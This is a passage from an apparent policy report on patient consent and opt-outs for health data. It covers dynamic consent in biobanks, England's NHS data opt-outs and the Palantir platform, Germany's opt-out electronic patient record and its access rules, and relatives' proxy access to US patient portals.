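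A stronger argument for offering choices is that they may keep participants who object to one particular use of their data. In CHRIS, 190 participants refused sharing through databases and still took part. Mascalzoni and colleagues argue that without the option, they might have stayed out or left later. This is plausible, although nobody asked the 190 what they would have done. The Australian figures also suggest that a worried minority makes good use of more detailed choices. Among couples who had contacted staff with questions about data, the 19 people who filled in the optional page said yes to only 26% of the questions.

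Bruns and Winkler object to the strict version of dynamic consent on principle. They argue that if participants need more information, researchers can tell them about every study under broad consent and let them withdraw. They also argue that more occasions to choose don't necessarily give people more autonomy. In their example, a donor named Melvin rejects a study because he pressed the wrong button, or because of an unconscious bias against the woman leading it, and they see no duty to honour such a choice. Their point about information is strong. But the Melvin example would also count against letting donors withdraw from broad consent, since a donor can do that by mistake or out of prejudice too, and Bruns and Winkler would not make him justify himself.

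Other critics fear that repeated requests will tire people. Haas and colleagues saw no such fatigue in the CTRL pilot, because over 90% of those who registered completed every step and nobody asked for less contact. But 509 of the 600 participants never registered, and people who tire of requests seldom report it. More importantly, CHRIS, RUDY and the two Australian projects did not routinely ask people to decide about each new study, so their results provide little evidence about the burden or benefits of the strict version.

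In surveys, many people say they want to be asked often. In one Swiss survey, *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks*, 39% wanted a request for each new project and 18% wanted to be asked only once. A Canadian study described in *A systematic literature review of attitudes towards secondary use and sharing* found that 80% wanted to review a general consent periodically. In CHRIS, 0.16% of participants changed any of their choices. That figure doesn't count people who reviewed a choice and kept it, so both results can be true. However, the CTRL log-ins suggest that few people review their choices.

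*Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* cites research on biobank participants that found their first preferences "do not dependably predict" their long-term opinions. If their opinions change but their recorded choices do not, the record gradually becomes inaccurate. CHRIS has since added prompts. Eurac Research says participants now hear about each new line of research and have a period in which to opt out. They don't have to make a decision each time, but those who don't respond are treated as having agreed.

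These doubts have affected policy. In 2025, an expert group on brain organoids (clusters of brain cells grown in a laboratory) declined to recommend dynamic consent for wide use. *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* explains that the group found the evidence of benefit too weak, worried about the cost, and expected researchers to avoid cell lines that donors could withdraw halfway through a project.

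### The limits of withdrawal

Withdrawing consent mainly affects future use of data and samples. When a RUDY participant narrows their consent, staff keep the affected data and samples but stop making them available for research. Anything staff have already anonymised stays in use. CHRIS participants who withdraw can ask for their samples to be destroyed.

Neither study can remove a participant's data from a finished result. CHRIS contributed to an analysis of the genetics of height that combined data from 5.4 million people in 281 studies. If a CHRIS participant withdraws now, the published figures will still include that person's data, and other scientists have already built on those figures. CHRIS also shares coded data with partners under binding agreements, so it may be able to make a partner stop using a participant's data, but somebody has to tell the partner and check that it complied.

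According to Phuyal, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data*, withdrawing consent under the EU's GDPR does not make earlier processing unlawful. The regulation also does not specify how a withdrawal should reach other organisations that have received the data, or what should happen to datasets derived from it and AI models trained on it. The timing of a withdrawal therefore matters. Someone who changes their mind after 18 days, the median among CHRIS participants who did so, may well act before any data has left the study, but after five years they probably cannot prevent much of what they object to.

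The European Health Data Space, an EU system for reusing health records that will phase in from 2029, relies less on individual consent. Public bodies will issue permits to use the data, and researchers will work on it inside secure systems that limit what they can export. That should leave fewer copies outside those systems to track down when someone objects, but Phuyal and colleagues expect that in many cases nobody will ask patients about individual projects.

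## England's opt-outs from the secondary use of patient data

The National Health Service (NHS) in England reuses patients' records for research and planning unless the patients object, and most have never made a choice about it. Since 2013, three national data programmes have led people to opt out, in one case more than a million in a month. The opt-out figures cover some 60 million people and reflect decisions that took effect, so they are some of the best evidence available on what people's silence means under an opt-out default.

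### The care.data leaflet

In 2013 NHS England, the body that ran the health service, announced care.data, a national database that would link the records of GPs (family doctors) with hospital records. Practices would send in each patient's records unless that patient objected. In January 2014 NHS England sent households a leaflet explaining the plan. The leaflet came unaddressed, often among advertising, and had no opt-out form, so people who noticed it and wanted to refuse had to contact their practice.

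Doctors and privacy campaigners protested, NHS England paused the scheme within weeks, and the government closed it in July 2016. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) attributes the scheme's failure to a lack of public trust in decisions about data sharing. By the time it closed, well over a million people had opted out, and their objections stayed on file afterwards.

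### Two opt-outs and a changing set of forms

The care.data years left England with two opt-outs. The GP Data Opt-out, formerly "type 1", stops a practice from passing on a patient's identifiable record for purposes other than care. The National Data Opt-out, which replaced "type 2", applies after data has left the practice or hospital. It stops NHS bodies from using confidential patient information for research and planning, but it does not cover anonymised data or uses the law requires. The counts below come from *Opt out rates over time*, a 2025 note by medConfidential, a medical privacy campaign group.

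| | GP Data Opt-out | National Data Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| How an adult registers it | Paper form to the practice | Online, one person at a time |
| Number in 2016 | 1,461,877 (2.59%) | 1,228,832 (2.2%) |
| Number in March 2025 | About 2.0 million (3.3%) | About 3.46 million (5.6%) |

In 2014 a family could register both opt-outs on one sheet of paper and hand it to their practice. Since the national opt-out took its present form in May 2018, a couple with a nine-year-old who want to keep the whole family's data out of research have needed a paper form for the practice, an online application from each parent, and another paper form that they post to a contact centre for the child. medConfidential calls this "punishment by paperwork". The website is probably easier for a single adult who wants only the national opt-out, but that adult would not learn from filling it in that the practice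 can still send the record.

Officials wrote to people aged 13 and over who had a type 2 opt-out to tell them it had become a national opt-out. According to medConfidential, they did not write to the other 55 million patients.

Some recorded refusals may not be patients' own choices either. medConfidential reports that fewer than ten practices account for 10% of all GP opt-outs, which would be about 200,000 people. NHS England's registration form for new patients has no question about the GP opt-out, and the group suggests that some practices may have treated the missing answer as a refusal, to be safe. If so, those practices opted patients out by default, and these patients may know as little about it as others do about their data going to researchers.

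### Six weeks in 2021

On 12 May 2021 the government launched General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a plan to collect coded GP records from across England in one pseudonymised database. Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, and whoever holds the key can reverse them. Patients had six weeks, until 23 June, to opt out. Officials published notices online and relied on practices to pass on the news instead of writing to every patient. Many people learned of the plan from campaigners and the press.

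Tazare and colleagues found from the NHS's published totals that 1,339,862 people registered a national opt-out between the end of May and the end of June. This raised the opt-out rate from 2.77% to 4.97% of people registered with a GP, and the rate reached 5.39% by November. In the almost three years before the launch, the total had grown by about 80,000. The government moved the deadline, then suspended the collection without setting a new date.

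The jump suggests that the earlier rate was low partly because few people had heard of the opt-out. Still, about 95% of patients did not use it even in a month of heavy publicity. As in Indianapolis, no comparable group had to opt in, so the figures don't measure how many patients were content to share. Germany's later change from opt-in to opt-out patient records allows a closer comparison.

Many of the people who opted out in June 2021 also seem to have used the wrong opt-out. Only the GP opt-out would have stopped a practice from handing over the record, while the national one would have limited some uses of it afterwards. medConfidential says that NHS England clearly signposted only the national opt-out, and that national opt-outs more than doubled while GP opt-outs rose by just a quarter. Both increases are measured from 2016, so they overstate how much changed in 2021. But the two numbers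 did diverge, after years in which, according to medConfidential, almost everyone who had one opt-out also had the other.

### Who opted out

By the end of June, 5.53% of women had opted out, compared with 4.41% of men. The rate among people in their forties more than doubled that month, from 2.89% to 6.04%, and people in their thirties had the highest rate, 6.37%. The rate was only 1.38% for children under ten, whose parents had to use the postal form, and 2.77% for people aged 90 and over.

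Opt-out rates varied more by place than by age or sex. Among the local NHS areas that Tazare and colleagues compared, the rate ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham. It more than tripled within the month in Leicester but rose by only a seventh in Blackpool. They found no clear link between opt-out rates and deprivation across 6,570 practices. That finding is a little less certain because they had to measure deprivation by the practice's postcode, and a practice in a poor street may have many well-off patients.

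### How opt-outs could distort research

Studies of NHS records lose some precision when people opt out. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of ten million adults that tests for a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With everyone included, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That chance falls to 78% if 5% of people opt out at random, and to 71% if 20% do. At England's present opt-out rates the loss is small, though it would be larger for very rare diseases.

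The greater worry is that people do not opt out at random. In another invented study, the researchers look for a link between anxiety and a rare cancer. They simulate ten million people, of whom 10% have anxiety and 1% have the cancer, with no connection between the two. If only anxiety affects whether people opt out, the study still gives the right answer. But if anxiety and cancer both affect it, the data can show a link that does not exist in the population. Patients with anxiety might then worry about cancer for no reason, and the health service might spend money monitoring them.

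Suppose, as a made-up example, that 5% of people with neither condition opt out, 10% of people with one of them, and 40% of people with both. In the whole population, 1% of people have the cancer, whether or not they are anxious. In the remaining data, 0.67% of anxious people and 0.95% of everyone else have it, so anxiety appears to protect against cancer. If only 15% of people with both conditions opt out, the two figures are almost identical, at about 0.95%. The distortion depends on how strongly opting out is concentrated among people with both conditions, which researchers cannot measure because people who opt out are missing from their data. Tazare and Strongman compare the problem to a jigsaw with pieces missing from an unknown part of the picture.

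medConfidential replies that the harm is always hypothetical. Staff of England's cancer registry predicted that the national opt-out would ruin their dataset, the group says, and it did not. Researchers used the GP data collected during the Covid pandemic, which left out everyone with a GP opt-out, and medConfidential argues that they would have announced any serious bias they found. It also says that projects that look for harm and find none rarely publish the result.

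This is a fair challenge to the claim that a 5% opt-out rate has already damaged research, since Tazare and colleagues offer a simulation and no example of a real study that went wrong. But the absence of reported bias is weak evidence that there is none, because researchers would need the missing records to detect it. An NHS body that lawfully holds the full records could settle much of this by running the same analysis with and without the people who opted out and publishing both results.

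### People who think they have opted out

Campaigners often say that about 20% of people in England believe they have opted out, when roughly 5% have. If so, for every person with a recorded objection, about three more wrongly think they have one. medConfidential repeats the figure but attributes it only to "various polling over time", says the wording of the question varied, and identifies no survey. Without the question and the sample, the 20% figure is a rough indication at best.

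Some gap is plausible. A patient may have filled in one form and assumed it covered both opt-outs, or may remember refusing something else, such as marketing calls. Survey respondents also tend to give answers that make them sound careful. Even if the true figure were 10%, about half of the people who believed they had objected would be wrong and would have no reason to check.

medConfidential also reports that close to half of people say they would opt out once someone neutrally describes the current rules to them, up from about 40% in 2014. The patients in Indianapolis who wanted fine control and then did not use it are a reason to discount such answers, and an actual rate near 50% is unlikely. The group's prediction is more modest. It expects that an honest publicity campaign would push the opt-out rate up towards 20%, and wonders why research bodies that favour a campaign expect it to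 fall.

### How the purpose widens

In 2020 the NHS began collecting GP data for use only in the pandemic. It excluded people with a GP opt-out but included people with a national one. According to medConfidential, the collection ran for years without controversy, and almost nobody objected.

The purpose of the pandemic data later expanded. In 2023, the group says, Health Data Research UK, a national research institute, began a project that fed the data into an AI model, and the public learned of it from a press release in 2025. The project's organisers evidently thought that comparing patients before and after Covid was close enough to the original purpose. In 2026, a government direction let UK Biobank, which relies on volunteers, reuse the data as well. In *Health Bill* (2026), a set of proposed amendments, medConfidential asks Parliament to repeal that direction.

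The Biobank case is easier to defend because Biobank's volunteers agreed to research on their health records. medConfidential accepts that researchers should be able to use this data as the volunteers wished, but objects to breaking a promise to every other patient in order to do so.

An opt-out default makes this kind of widening easy. When an organisation collects data for a purpose that few people would refuse, such as treatment or an emergency, few people opt out, and the nearly complete dataset becomes valuable for other purposes. The organisation, or somebody it works with, then proposes a new use for the data it already holds. It treats people who didn't opt out of the original use as not having objected to the new one, so nobody has to persuade patients that the new purpose is a good one.

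This can happen without bad motives, and the new use may do a great deal of good. Tazare and Strongman point out that research on health records helped establish the safety of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and identify the people at highest risk from Covid. Asking every patient for consent again before each study would be as impractical here as it is for biobanks. But the people who benefit from the wider use should not be the only ones who decide whether it fits the original promise. The makers of AI assistants connected to medical records could be similarly tempted to reuse data they receive for one person's care, since it would be useful for many other purposes.

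### Palantir and the Federated Data Platform

In November 2023 NHS England awarded the contract for a Federated Data Platform to a group of companies led by Palantir, an American data analysis company that also works for armed forces. The software connects records that hospitals and other NHS organisations keep in different systems, so that staff can, for instance, match patients on a waiting list to free operating theatres. Powell (2026) explains in a briefing for MPs, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, that each hospital trust controls the data in its own version, and that NHS England runs a national version with names and NHS numbers removed.

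Patients cannot opt out of the platform. The government explained why in February 2026, in its response to Smith (2026), *Introduce an NHS data opt-out & require a consultation for system expansions*, a petition that had about 28,000 signatures by July. According to the response, local versions of the platform use confidential information only for direct care, and the national version contains no confidential information to which the opt-out would apply. The data first passes through a national intake system, where the opt-out does not apply because a ministerial direction legally requires the processing. NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification* confirms that the intake system handles identifiable data.

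On the government's account, then, the opt-out has not been overridden, because nothing on the platform falls within it. That could change if the platform's uses change. In a written answer to Parliament titled *NHS: Databases*, Ahmed (2026), then a health minister, said that the opt-out "does not currently apply", because of the products in use at the time. Smyth (2025), answering under the same title a year earlier, had also allowed for a future change. In its response to the petition, the government promises to consult patient groups and regulators before the platform takes on new kinds of use, and says that opt-outs will apply where the policy requires.

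To tell people about the opt-out, the response lists advisory panels, a website where the public can ask questions, and briefings for MPs and NHS organisations, but it doesn't mention a letter to patients. In July 2026 the National Data Guardian (2026), the government's independent adviser on patient confidentiality, removed from a public statement a passage explaining how the opt-out relates to the platform, saying it was outside the statement's subject.

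Even so, patients registered about 60,000 new national opt-outs in four months, the health minister James Frith reported in a letter of 21 August 2026 to the chair of the Commons health committee. Opt-outs had also risen by about 20,000 when NHS England announced the platform in 2023. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reports that Frith attributed the recent rise to media interest but worried that mistrust of Palantir would make people less willing to share data.

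The 60,000 opt-outs are about 0.1% of the population, and the 2021 programme produced more than twenty times as many in a quarter of the time. However, Frith's comparison starts from the wrong rate. The letter gives the opt-out rate before the 2021 programme as below 1%, but it was 2.77% according to the NHS totals that Tazare and colleagues used, and it had passed 2% by 2016. The lower figure leaves out the people who opted out over care.data, so it makes 2021 look like an isolated loss of trust when it was the second in a decade.

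If the government's account of the platform is right, these 60,000 people have withdrawn their data from other research and planning, including studies unrelated to Palantir, but not from the platform itself. As in 2021, people used the opt-out they could find, which did not do what many of them probably wanted. By the end of September, 44,000 others had filed objections to the platform under data protection law, and NHS England said it would respond, according to *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026).

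In November Frith told MPs that the contract would run until 2029, with a tender for its replacement starting in the second half of 2027. Two parliamentary committees had called for the contract to end (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The decision settles who will run the platform for the next few years, but it does not let patients opt out of the platform.

### The single patient record

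The Health Bill, which the government published in May 2026, would allow ministers to create a single patient record for everyone in England. According to Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?*, ministers could compel every part of the NHS, including GPs, to supply data for it. The government's fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), says regulations will specify who must share data and who may see it. Ministers want all patients to be able to view a core set of their data in the NHS app from 2028.

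The fact sheet describes a public consultation exercise with 2,000 people, most of whom supported a single patient record. Many patients assume that one already exists. One obvious use is letting emergency doctors see the allergies of patients they don't know.

The Bill creates no new legal route for secondary use. Researchers and planners could draw on the record only where another law already allows it, such as the 2002 regulations on the control of patient information. Understanding Patient Data's *The Single Patient Record* (2026), a briefing for MPs from an independent body that supports research on health data, notes that the government is reviewing the national opt-out and may reform the 2002 regulations to speed up researchers' access. Ministers could therefore widen the uses of the record without amending the Bill. The briefing calls for clear limits in advance, including a ban on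 use for marketing or insurance without consent, and warns that lawful programmes such as care.data failed because people felt badly informed or shut out.

medConfidential wants Parliament to write the national opt-out into the Bill itself, so that it would block every use of the record outside a list of exempt purposes, mainly direct care. In medConfidential's *Second Reading of the Health Bill* the group predicts that without this, officials will weaken the opt-out whenever they can. That is a hostile reading of officials' motives, but the proposal does not depend on it. A promise in an act is harder to change quietly than one in a policy, whoever is in office.

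Whether patients can opt out of the record's main use, direct care, is still unsettled. The government's announcement, *Better patient care as NHS set to introduce single patient record*, promises patients "choice over how their data is used", but the fact sheet describes no way to opt out. *The Single Patient Record*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, points out that patients can refuse the existing Summary Care Record, a short national file of medicines and allergies. Understanding Patient Data said in May that ministers had not fully resolved whether patients could refuse its much larger successor. The Bill had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by late October, and on 1 December PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) was still arguing for patients' rights to be included in the Bill.

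GP leaders have told Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, that they will keep reminding worried patients of their right to use the National Data Opt-out. The opt-out does not cover direct care, so it would not keep a patient's data out of the single record.

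## Germany's change from opt-in to opt-out patient records

From 2021, patients in Germany could get an electronic patient record (*elektronische Patientenakte*, ePA) only if they asked for one. The record collects documents from the practices and hospitals that treat them. Since January 2025, health insurers have created one for everyone with statutory insurance who does not object.

The effect of switching to opt-out is hard to isolate because doctors have also had to add new documents to the record since October 2025. Patients who open it now may therefore find more in it than early users did.

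### Enrolment and use

*ePA für alle* (Brandl, Kröner and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey from 2021 and 2022, when the electronic patient record (ePA) was still opt-in. Almost everyone surveyed had heard of the ePA, but only about a fifth said they actively used it. Many felt badly informed, doubted that it would help them or worried about privacy, and having to opt in was itself an obstacle. The respondents were probably keener on a digital record than most Germans, so uptake in the whole population was likely lower.

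In 2023 the government proposed changing patient records from opt-in to opt-out. According to the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI)'s *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2023), the aim was to realise more of the record's potential.

By April 2026 nearly 73 million records existed, according to *Ein Jahr ePA für alle* (2026), a fact sheet from gematik, the agency that sets the technical rules for Germany's health network. Few people had objected. In November 2025 the commissioner's office polled 1,500 adults with statutory insurance, and 7% said they had objected, according to a summary by the company projekt29. More than half of them gave data protection and security as their main reason. The same month, the federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) polled 1,000 people who had heard of the record. Its *Elektronische Patientenakte*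 (2026) reports that 9% of them had objected or deleted their record, which matches the commissioner's figure within the margin of error.

The new default gave tens of millions of people a record without their doing anything, but it turned few of them into users:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Records, April 2026 (gematik) | Nearly 73 million |
| Registered GesundheitsIDs, a login for managing the record, April 2026 (gematik) | About 5.1 million |
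| People who said they managed their record in some way, November 2025 (vzbv) | 18% |
| People who said they did not manage it, November 2025 (vzbv) | 71% |
| Active users among people who had not objected, November 2025 (commissioner's survey, cited by Brandl and colleagues) | 12% |

The number of logins is about 7% of the number of records. This is a rough guide to use, because people can also unlock the app with their insurance card or identity card, some who have the login may never open their record, and the 73 million include children. But it suggests that the surveys don't understate use. In the commissioner's survey, 45% planned to start using their record within six months. Five months later, the number of logins was far below that level, and the other ways of unlocking the app are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

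vzbv asked the people who did not manage their record why not, and let them give several reasons. Three quarters had not looked into it yet, and a third saw no personal benefit. Far fewer mentioned worries about security (13%), too little say over who sees which data (13%), general complexity (11%) or trouble with the set-up or the technology (8%).

The low figure for technical trouble may be misleading, because people who never try to set up the app don't find out how hard it is. At a panel that Brandl and colleagues organised, an audience member complained of a six-step registration. Thomas Moormann of the consumer federation said that people contact their insurer, hear back late or not at all, and eventually give up. The speakers from an insurer and a software company defended the effort as necessary for security, and one compared it to getting a credit card. Another citizen had completed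 the set-up but found few documents in the record.

Doctors and pharmacists use it much more. According to gematik, up to 93,000 medical and dental practices open patients' records each week, and health professionals and others retrieve more than 21 million medication lists. The typical German patient therefore has a record that other people read and write under settings the patient has never seen.

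### What people's silence meant

The 7% objection rate does not show how many of the other 93% agreed. The commissioner's survey is a better test of agreement because it also asked people what they wanted, and projekt29 reports that 85% wanted to keep their record. If the other 15% include the 7% who had objected, about 8% had neither objected nor said that they wanted a record. The default seems to have given most people the outcome they wanted on whether to have a record, although some of them might never have asked for one.

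However, many of the people who stayed silent did not know they were making a decision. More than four in ten wrongly believed that a record is created only after the patient registers or installs an app. Someone who believes this would think they could avoid having a record by doing nothing. Their silence can't count as agreement, even if they are later pleased with the result.

Insurers wrote to their members before the change, according to Brandl and colleagues. But when vzbv asked how people had heard of the record, only 45% mentioned a personal letter or message from their insurer, compared with 74% who mentioned the media.

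A patient's silence is even weaker evidence of consent to research. The law allows researchers to use pseudonymised data from the record unless the patient objects separately, and 74% of respondents in the consumer federation's survey did not know this. More than two thirds of people in the commissioner's survey said they would provide such data, so a majority may well support this use. But a low number of objections would add almost nothing to that evidence while so many patients are unaware of the plan.

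The objection rate is most useful as a minimum. At least 7% of people disliked the record enough to refuse it and knew how to refuse. The rate does not measure how many others would have refused if they had understood the choice, or which uses of the record they would have refused.

### Opt-in and opt-out in other studies

Studies of research consent also find much higher participation under opt-out. De Man and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies in which researchers sought to reuse routine health data. The results were:

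| Studies | Consent under opt-in | Consent under opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| 13 that used opt-in only | 84% (weighted average) | – |
| 1 that used opt-out only | – | 96.8% |
| 1 that used both | 21% | 95.6% |

The only study that used both opt-in and opt-out is the closest to a direct test, and in it the default changed participation by almost 75 percentage points. Participation can still be high under opt-in, as the 84% average shows. It probably depends largely on whether someone puts the question to people directly. In the Australian genetic screening project, for example, far more couples answered an optional page once it was part of enrolment.

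The two opt-out rates, by contrast, are close to each other and to the rates in Germany and England. The programmes differed in purpose, in how well people understood them and in how much people trusted them. Participation stayed above 90% despite these differences, so it is a poor measure of how people feel about any one programme. With only two opt-out groups in the review, this pattern is suggestive, and de Man and colleagues warn that the populations and procedures varied too widely for general conclusions.

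The review also found that opt-in produced less representative groups. People who consented were more likely to be men and to have more education, higher incomes and socioeconomic status. This is a serious argument for opt-out, since research on such a group may miss the illnesses of poorer patients.

Germany's change has only partly removed this inequality. Poor and less educated patients now have records too, but projekt29 reports that active users are especially likely to be under 40 or better educated. Social differences now affect who controls what others see in a record, whereas under opt-in they affected who had one.

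*Opt-In Consent Policies* (2020) compared American hospitals using data from 2016, when seven states required patients to opt in before hospitals shared their records electronically and 15 let patients opt out. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, it found that those in opt-in states were 7.8 percentage points more likely to report that complex privacy rules made it hard to tell whether they could share records. The link held only among hospitals with less advanced technology.

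The more advanced hospitals sent an electronic summary with 42% of transferred patients in opt-in states and 45% in opt-out states, and the difference disappeared after adjustment. The similarity is surprising because earlier research cited in the article found that more than 95% of patients took part in record exchanges under opt-out and 19% under opt-in. One possible reason is that the measure counted any electronic summary, including those sent without a shared exchange. It also covered only hospitals in a federal programme that required them to send summaries for at least a tenth of transfers. The comparison is therefore better evidence that opt-in adds paperwork for poorly equipped hospitals than that it has no effect on sharing.

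### What the insurance card opens

Since most German patients never touch the settings, the default decides who can read their records. Patients hand over their insurance card at a visit anyway, and when staff read the card, the ePA treats this as proof that they are treating the patient and gives them access. GKV-Spitzenverband's *Informationsmaterial nach § 343 Abs. 1a SGB V* (2026), a guide for patients from the national association of statutory insurers, lists how long the access lasts:

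| Default access | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| 90 days | Doctors', dentists' and psychotherapists' practices; nursing and elderly care services; midwives; physiotherapists and similar therapists |
| 3 days | Pharmacies; paramedics; company doctors; public health offices |

Company doctors and public health offices also need the patient's consent beforehand. For everyone else, presenting the card is enough unless the patient has objected. Reading the card again extends the access period. In the app, patients can set a different period for a particular practice, from one day to no limit, or give access without a visit.

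The permission covers all the medical staff of a practice or hospital department. The record logs each access, and the practice must keep its own log of which employee was responsible. The law also limits what each profession may do. For example, a pharmacy can update the medication plan and read diagnoses, but it can't open the booklet that records dental check-ups.

These caps are loose. A physiotherapy practice may add only documents from its own field but can read findings from other fields, so staff treating a sprained ankle could have access to a psychotherapist's report for 90 days. The law forbids them to look at anything they don't need for the treatment, but as with the override in Indianapolis, compliance depends on their restraint.

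Stricter rules apply to some sensitive data. Before adding information about mental illness, sexually transmitted infections or abortions, a practice must tell the patient about the right to object. It may add genetic test results only with the patient's express consent, in writing or electronic form. The ePA thus combines an opt-out for most documents with an opt-in for a few, so patients make fewer decisions than if they had to decide about every item.

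The time limit is the most useful part of this design for AI agents. Access begins when the patient starts something, such as a visit, and ends without the patient having to remember to revoke it. The biobank studies found that very few people return to change a permission, so an expiry date protects many more of them than a revocation button does. But the German periods could be shorter. Ninety days is long for a single appointment, and access never expires for a patient who visits every two months.

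### Blocking a practice or hiding a document

Patients who want something other than the default have these options, according to GKV-Spitzenverband:

| What the patient wants to restrict | How | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One practice | Object in the app or through the insurer's ombuds office | The practice loses access to the whole record |
| One document or a category of documents | Hide it in the app | No practice, hospital or pharmacy can see it |
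| All medication data, for one practice | Hide it in the app | That practice cannot see the medication list or plan; others can |
| A single entry in the medication list | No option | The entry stays visible with the rest of the list |

A patient can also object at the reception desk, but nobody enters the objection in the ePA, and it may apply only to that visit.

Suppose a patient wants her family doctor to see a psychiatrist's letter but doesn't want her dentist to see it. If she hides the letter, her family doctor can't see it either. If she blocks her dentist, the dentist also loses access to her allergies and medicines. She could make the letter visible before each appointment with her family doctor and hide it again afterwards, but every other practice with current access could read it while it was visible.

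Hiding and blocking do not affect copies that a practice has already saved in its own files, which it keeps because the law requires doctors to keep complete treatment records. Deletion is permanent and may destroy the only available copy of some prescription data, so the insurers' guide advises patients to consider hiding documents first.

People without the app can't view their record, hide or delete a document, or change how long a practice has access. The ombuds office can block a practice's access for them, but the insurer has neither the legal right nor the technical means to read the record out to them.

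Patients can also appoint a representative, who manages the record through their own app. The representative has nearly all the patient's powers, but can't close the record or appoint anyone else. The log records what representatives do, so this is delegation rather than impersonation. A patient can appoint a representative by using her card and PIN on the representative's phone. The permission never expires, and removing it requires an app, because the ombuds office can't do it. A patient who appoints her son because she has no smartphone would need to find a device to remove him.

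### The argument over single documents

The first version of the record gave patients even coarser control over access. Slides published by the industry association Bitkom (2021) show a record with two compartments, one for documents from doctors and hospitals and one for the patient's own. Patients could only give a practice access to a whole compartment. The slides use a dental report and an HIV test result as examples, and a dentist allowed to read the dental report could also have read the HIV result.

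Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data protection commissioner, warned in August 2020 that introducing the patient record solely as the law prescribed would breach the GDPR, and that he would have to act against the insurers he supervised. But the law firm Redeker concluded in a legal opinion that the GDPR does not require patients to be able to consent to each document separately.

Both positions concerned an opt-in record whose controls were to be developed in stages under the law. Some people who used a later opt-in version may therefore have had finer control than the present record offers. Patients today can't show an ordinary document to one doctor and hide it from another. They can do this only with their medication data, and only with all of it together.

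The exception does not satisfy everyone. LBfMmB (2026), in a statement on behalf of disabled people in Berlin, says that a drug can reveal a diagnosis, as HIV medicines and antipsychotics do, and calls for patients to be able to hide a single medicine when a particular treatment does not require it. According to the insurers' guide, patients can't delete single entries because an incomplete list could make treatment less safe. That is a good reason for caution, since a doctor who sees five of six medicines may assume there are only five. But currently a patient who wants to conceal one drug has to conceal all of them, which leaves the doctor with even less information.

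Some people also fear that patients with too many settings would switch off too much and make the record less useful. The current commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, considers this fear unfounded. According to projekt29, 83% of respondents in her survey wanted extensive settings, but more than two thirds would still share their main medical documents with everyone treating them. The survey measured only stated intentions, but the Indianapolis trial supports her view, because most patients there did not restrict anyone's access even when given a form to do so.

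The greater risk is that few people will use new settings. In the consumer federation's survey, control over who sees which data was the most popular feature, wanted by 68%, but 71% did not manage their record. Most patients would therefore benefit more if providers such as the physiotherapist could see less by default.

### The 2026 bill

The government sent parliament a new health data bill in August 2026, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für Daten und digitale Innovation im Gesundheitswesen* (Bundesregierung, 2026). It would let ombuds offices set up, manage and remove representatives, so people could remove one without an app. It would also widen pharmacists' access to the record so they can check more thoroughly that a patient's medicines are safe together. The government's summary of the main changes does not mention a way to hide a document from only one doctor. The Bundestag, the lower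 house, gave the bill its first reading on 8 October.

The most disputed part concerns insurers, who may add data to the record today but can't read it. Under an earlier draft of the bill, insurers could analyse data from the record to detect health risks if the patient consents and uses an additional application from the insurer, according to the German Medical Association's statement (Bundesärztekammer, 2026). The bill would also make such applications easier to introduce. The family doctors' association calls the plan a "breach of the dam" and fears that insurers will see patients' most intimate data (n-tv, *Hausärzte sehen "Dammbruch" in geplantem Digitalgesetz*, 2026).

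The consent requirement answers part of this objection, because an insurer would get nothing from a patient who stays silent. But insurers also supply the apps patients use to manage their records. An insurer could ask for consent while offering a useful service, such as a warning about heart disease, and patients may agree in order to get it without thinking much about who will read the record.

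## Patient portals and the relatives who log in as the patient

In Germany, a patient's representative uses their own app, and the log records what the representative does. Many American hospitals offer relatives a similar arrangement, but relatives often log in as the patient instead. That practice is the closest health care precedent for an AI agent that acts with its user's password.

A patient portal is a website or app where patients read test results and doctors' notes, book appointments, renew prescriptions and write to clinicians. A patient who wants help from her daughter can register her daughter for a proxy account, also called shared access, which gives the daughter her own username and password for her mother's record. *Shared Access to Patient Portals for Older Adults* explains that clinicians can then tell who is writing to them, and that the patient has more control over granting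 and revoking access. Using a proxy account is a form of delegation, while logging in with the mother's password is impersonation, even if her mother gave it to her.

### What hospitals told a caller

In 2020 the computer scientist Celine Latulipe and her colleagues tested hospitals' practice in a study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. According to the University of Manitoba's *Security and privacy risks with patient portal accounts in US hospitals*, an interviewer approached staff at 102 American hospitals, posing as a middle-aged woman whose elderly mother was moving to the area, and asked whether she could have an account to help manage her mother's health.

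Reuters Health reported that 69 hospitals offered proxy accounts to caregivers of adults, 26 did not, and staff at seven did not know. Only 13 of the 69 let patients limit the types of information a proxy could see. When the interviewer asked about sharing the mother's password, staff at 42 of 94 hospitals endorsed it. Latulipe said this advice probably broke the portals' terms of service, and she also considered it a HIPAA violation.

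Staff may have described their hospital's policy wrongly, but a caller would probably act on what they said. *An environmental scan of shared access to patient portals* also found a lack of limits, with only two of 20 health systems reporting that they let patients give different proxies different privileges. So at most hospitals, a proxy account identified the relative but did little to restrict what they could see.

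### How many relatives use the patient's login

*Patient Portals to Support Care Partner Engagement in Adolescent and Adult Populations* (Gleason, Peereboom and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 studies. All six that counted registrations for adult patients found a registered proxy on fewer than 3% of portal accounts. More patients than that seem to need help. In two studies, one of people with diabetes and one of people aged 85 and over, relatives and other helpers wrote 20% to 60% of messages while logged in as the patient. In another study the share was below 5%, so the practice varies widely between groups of patients.

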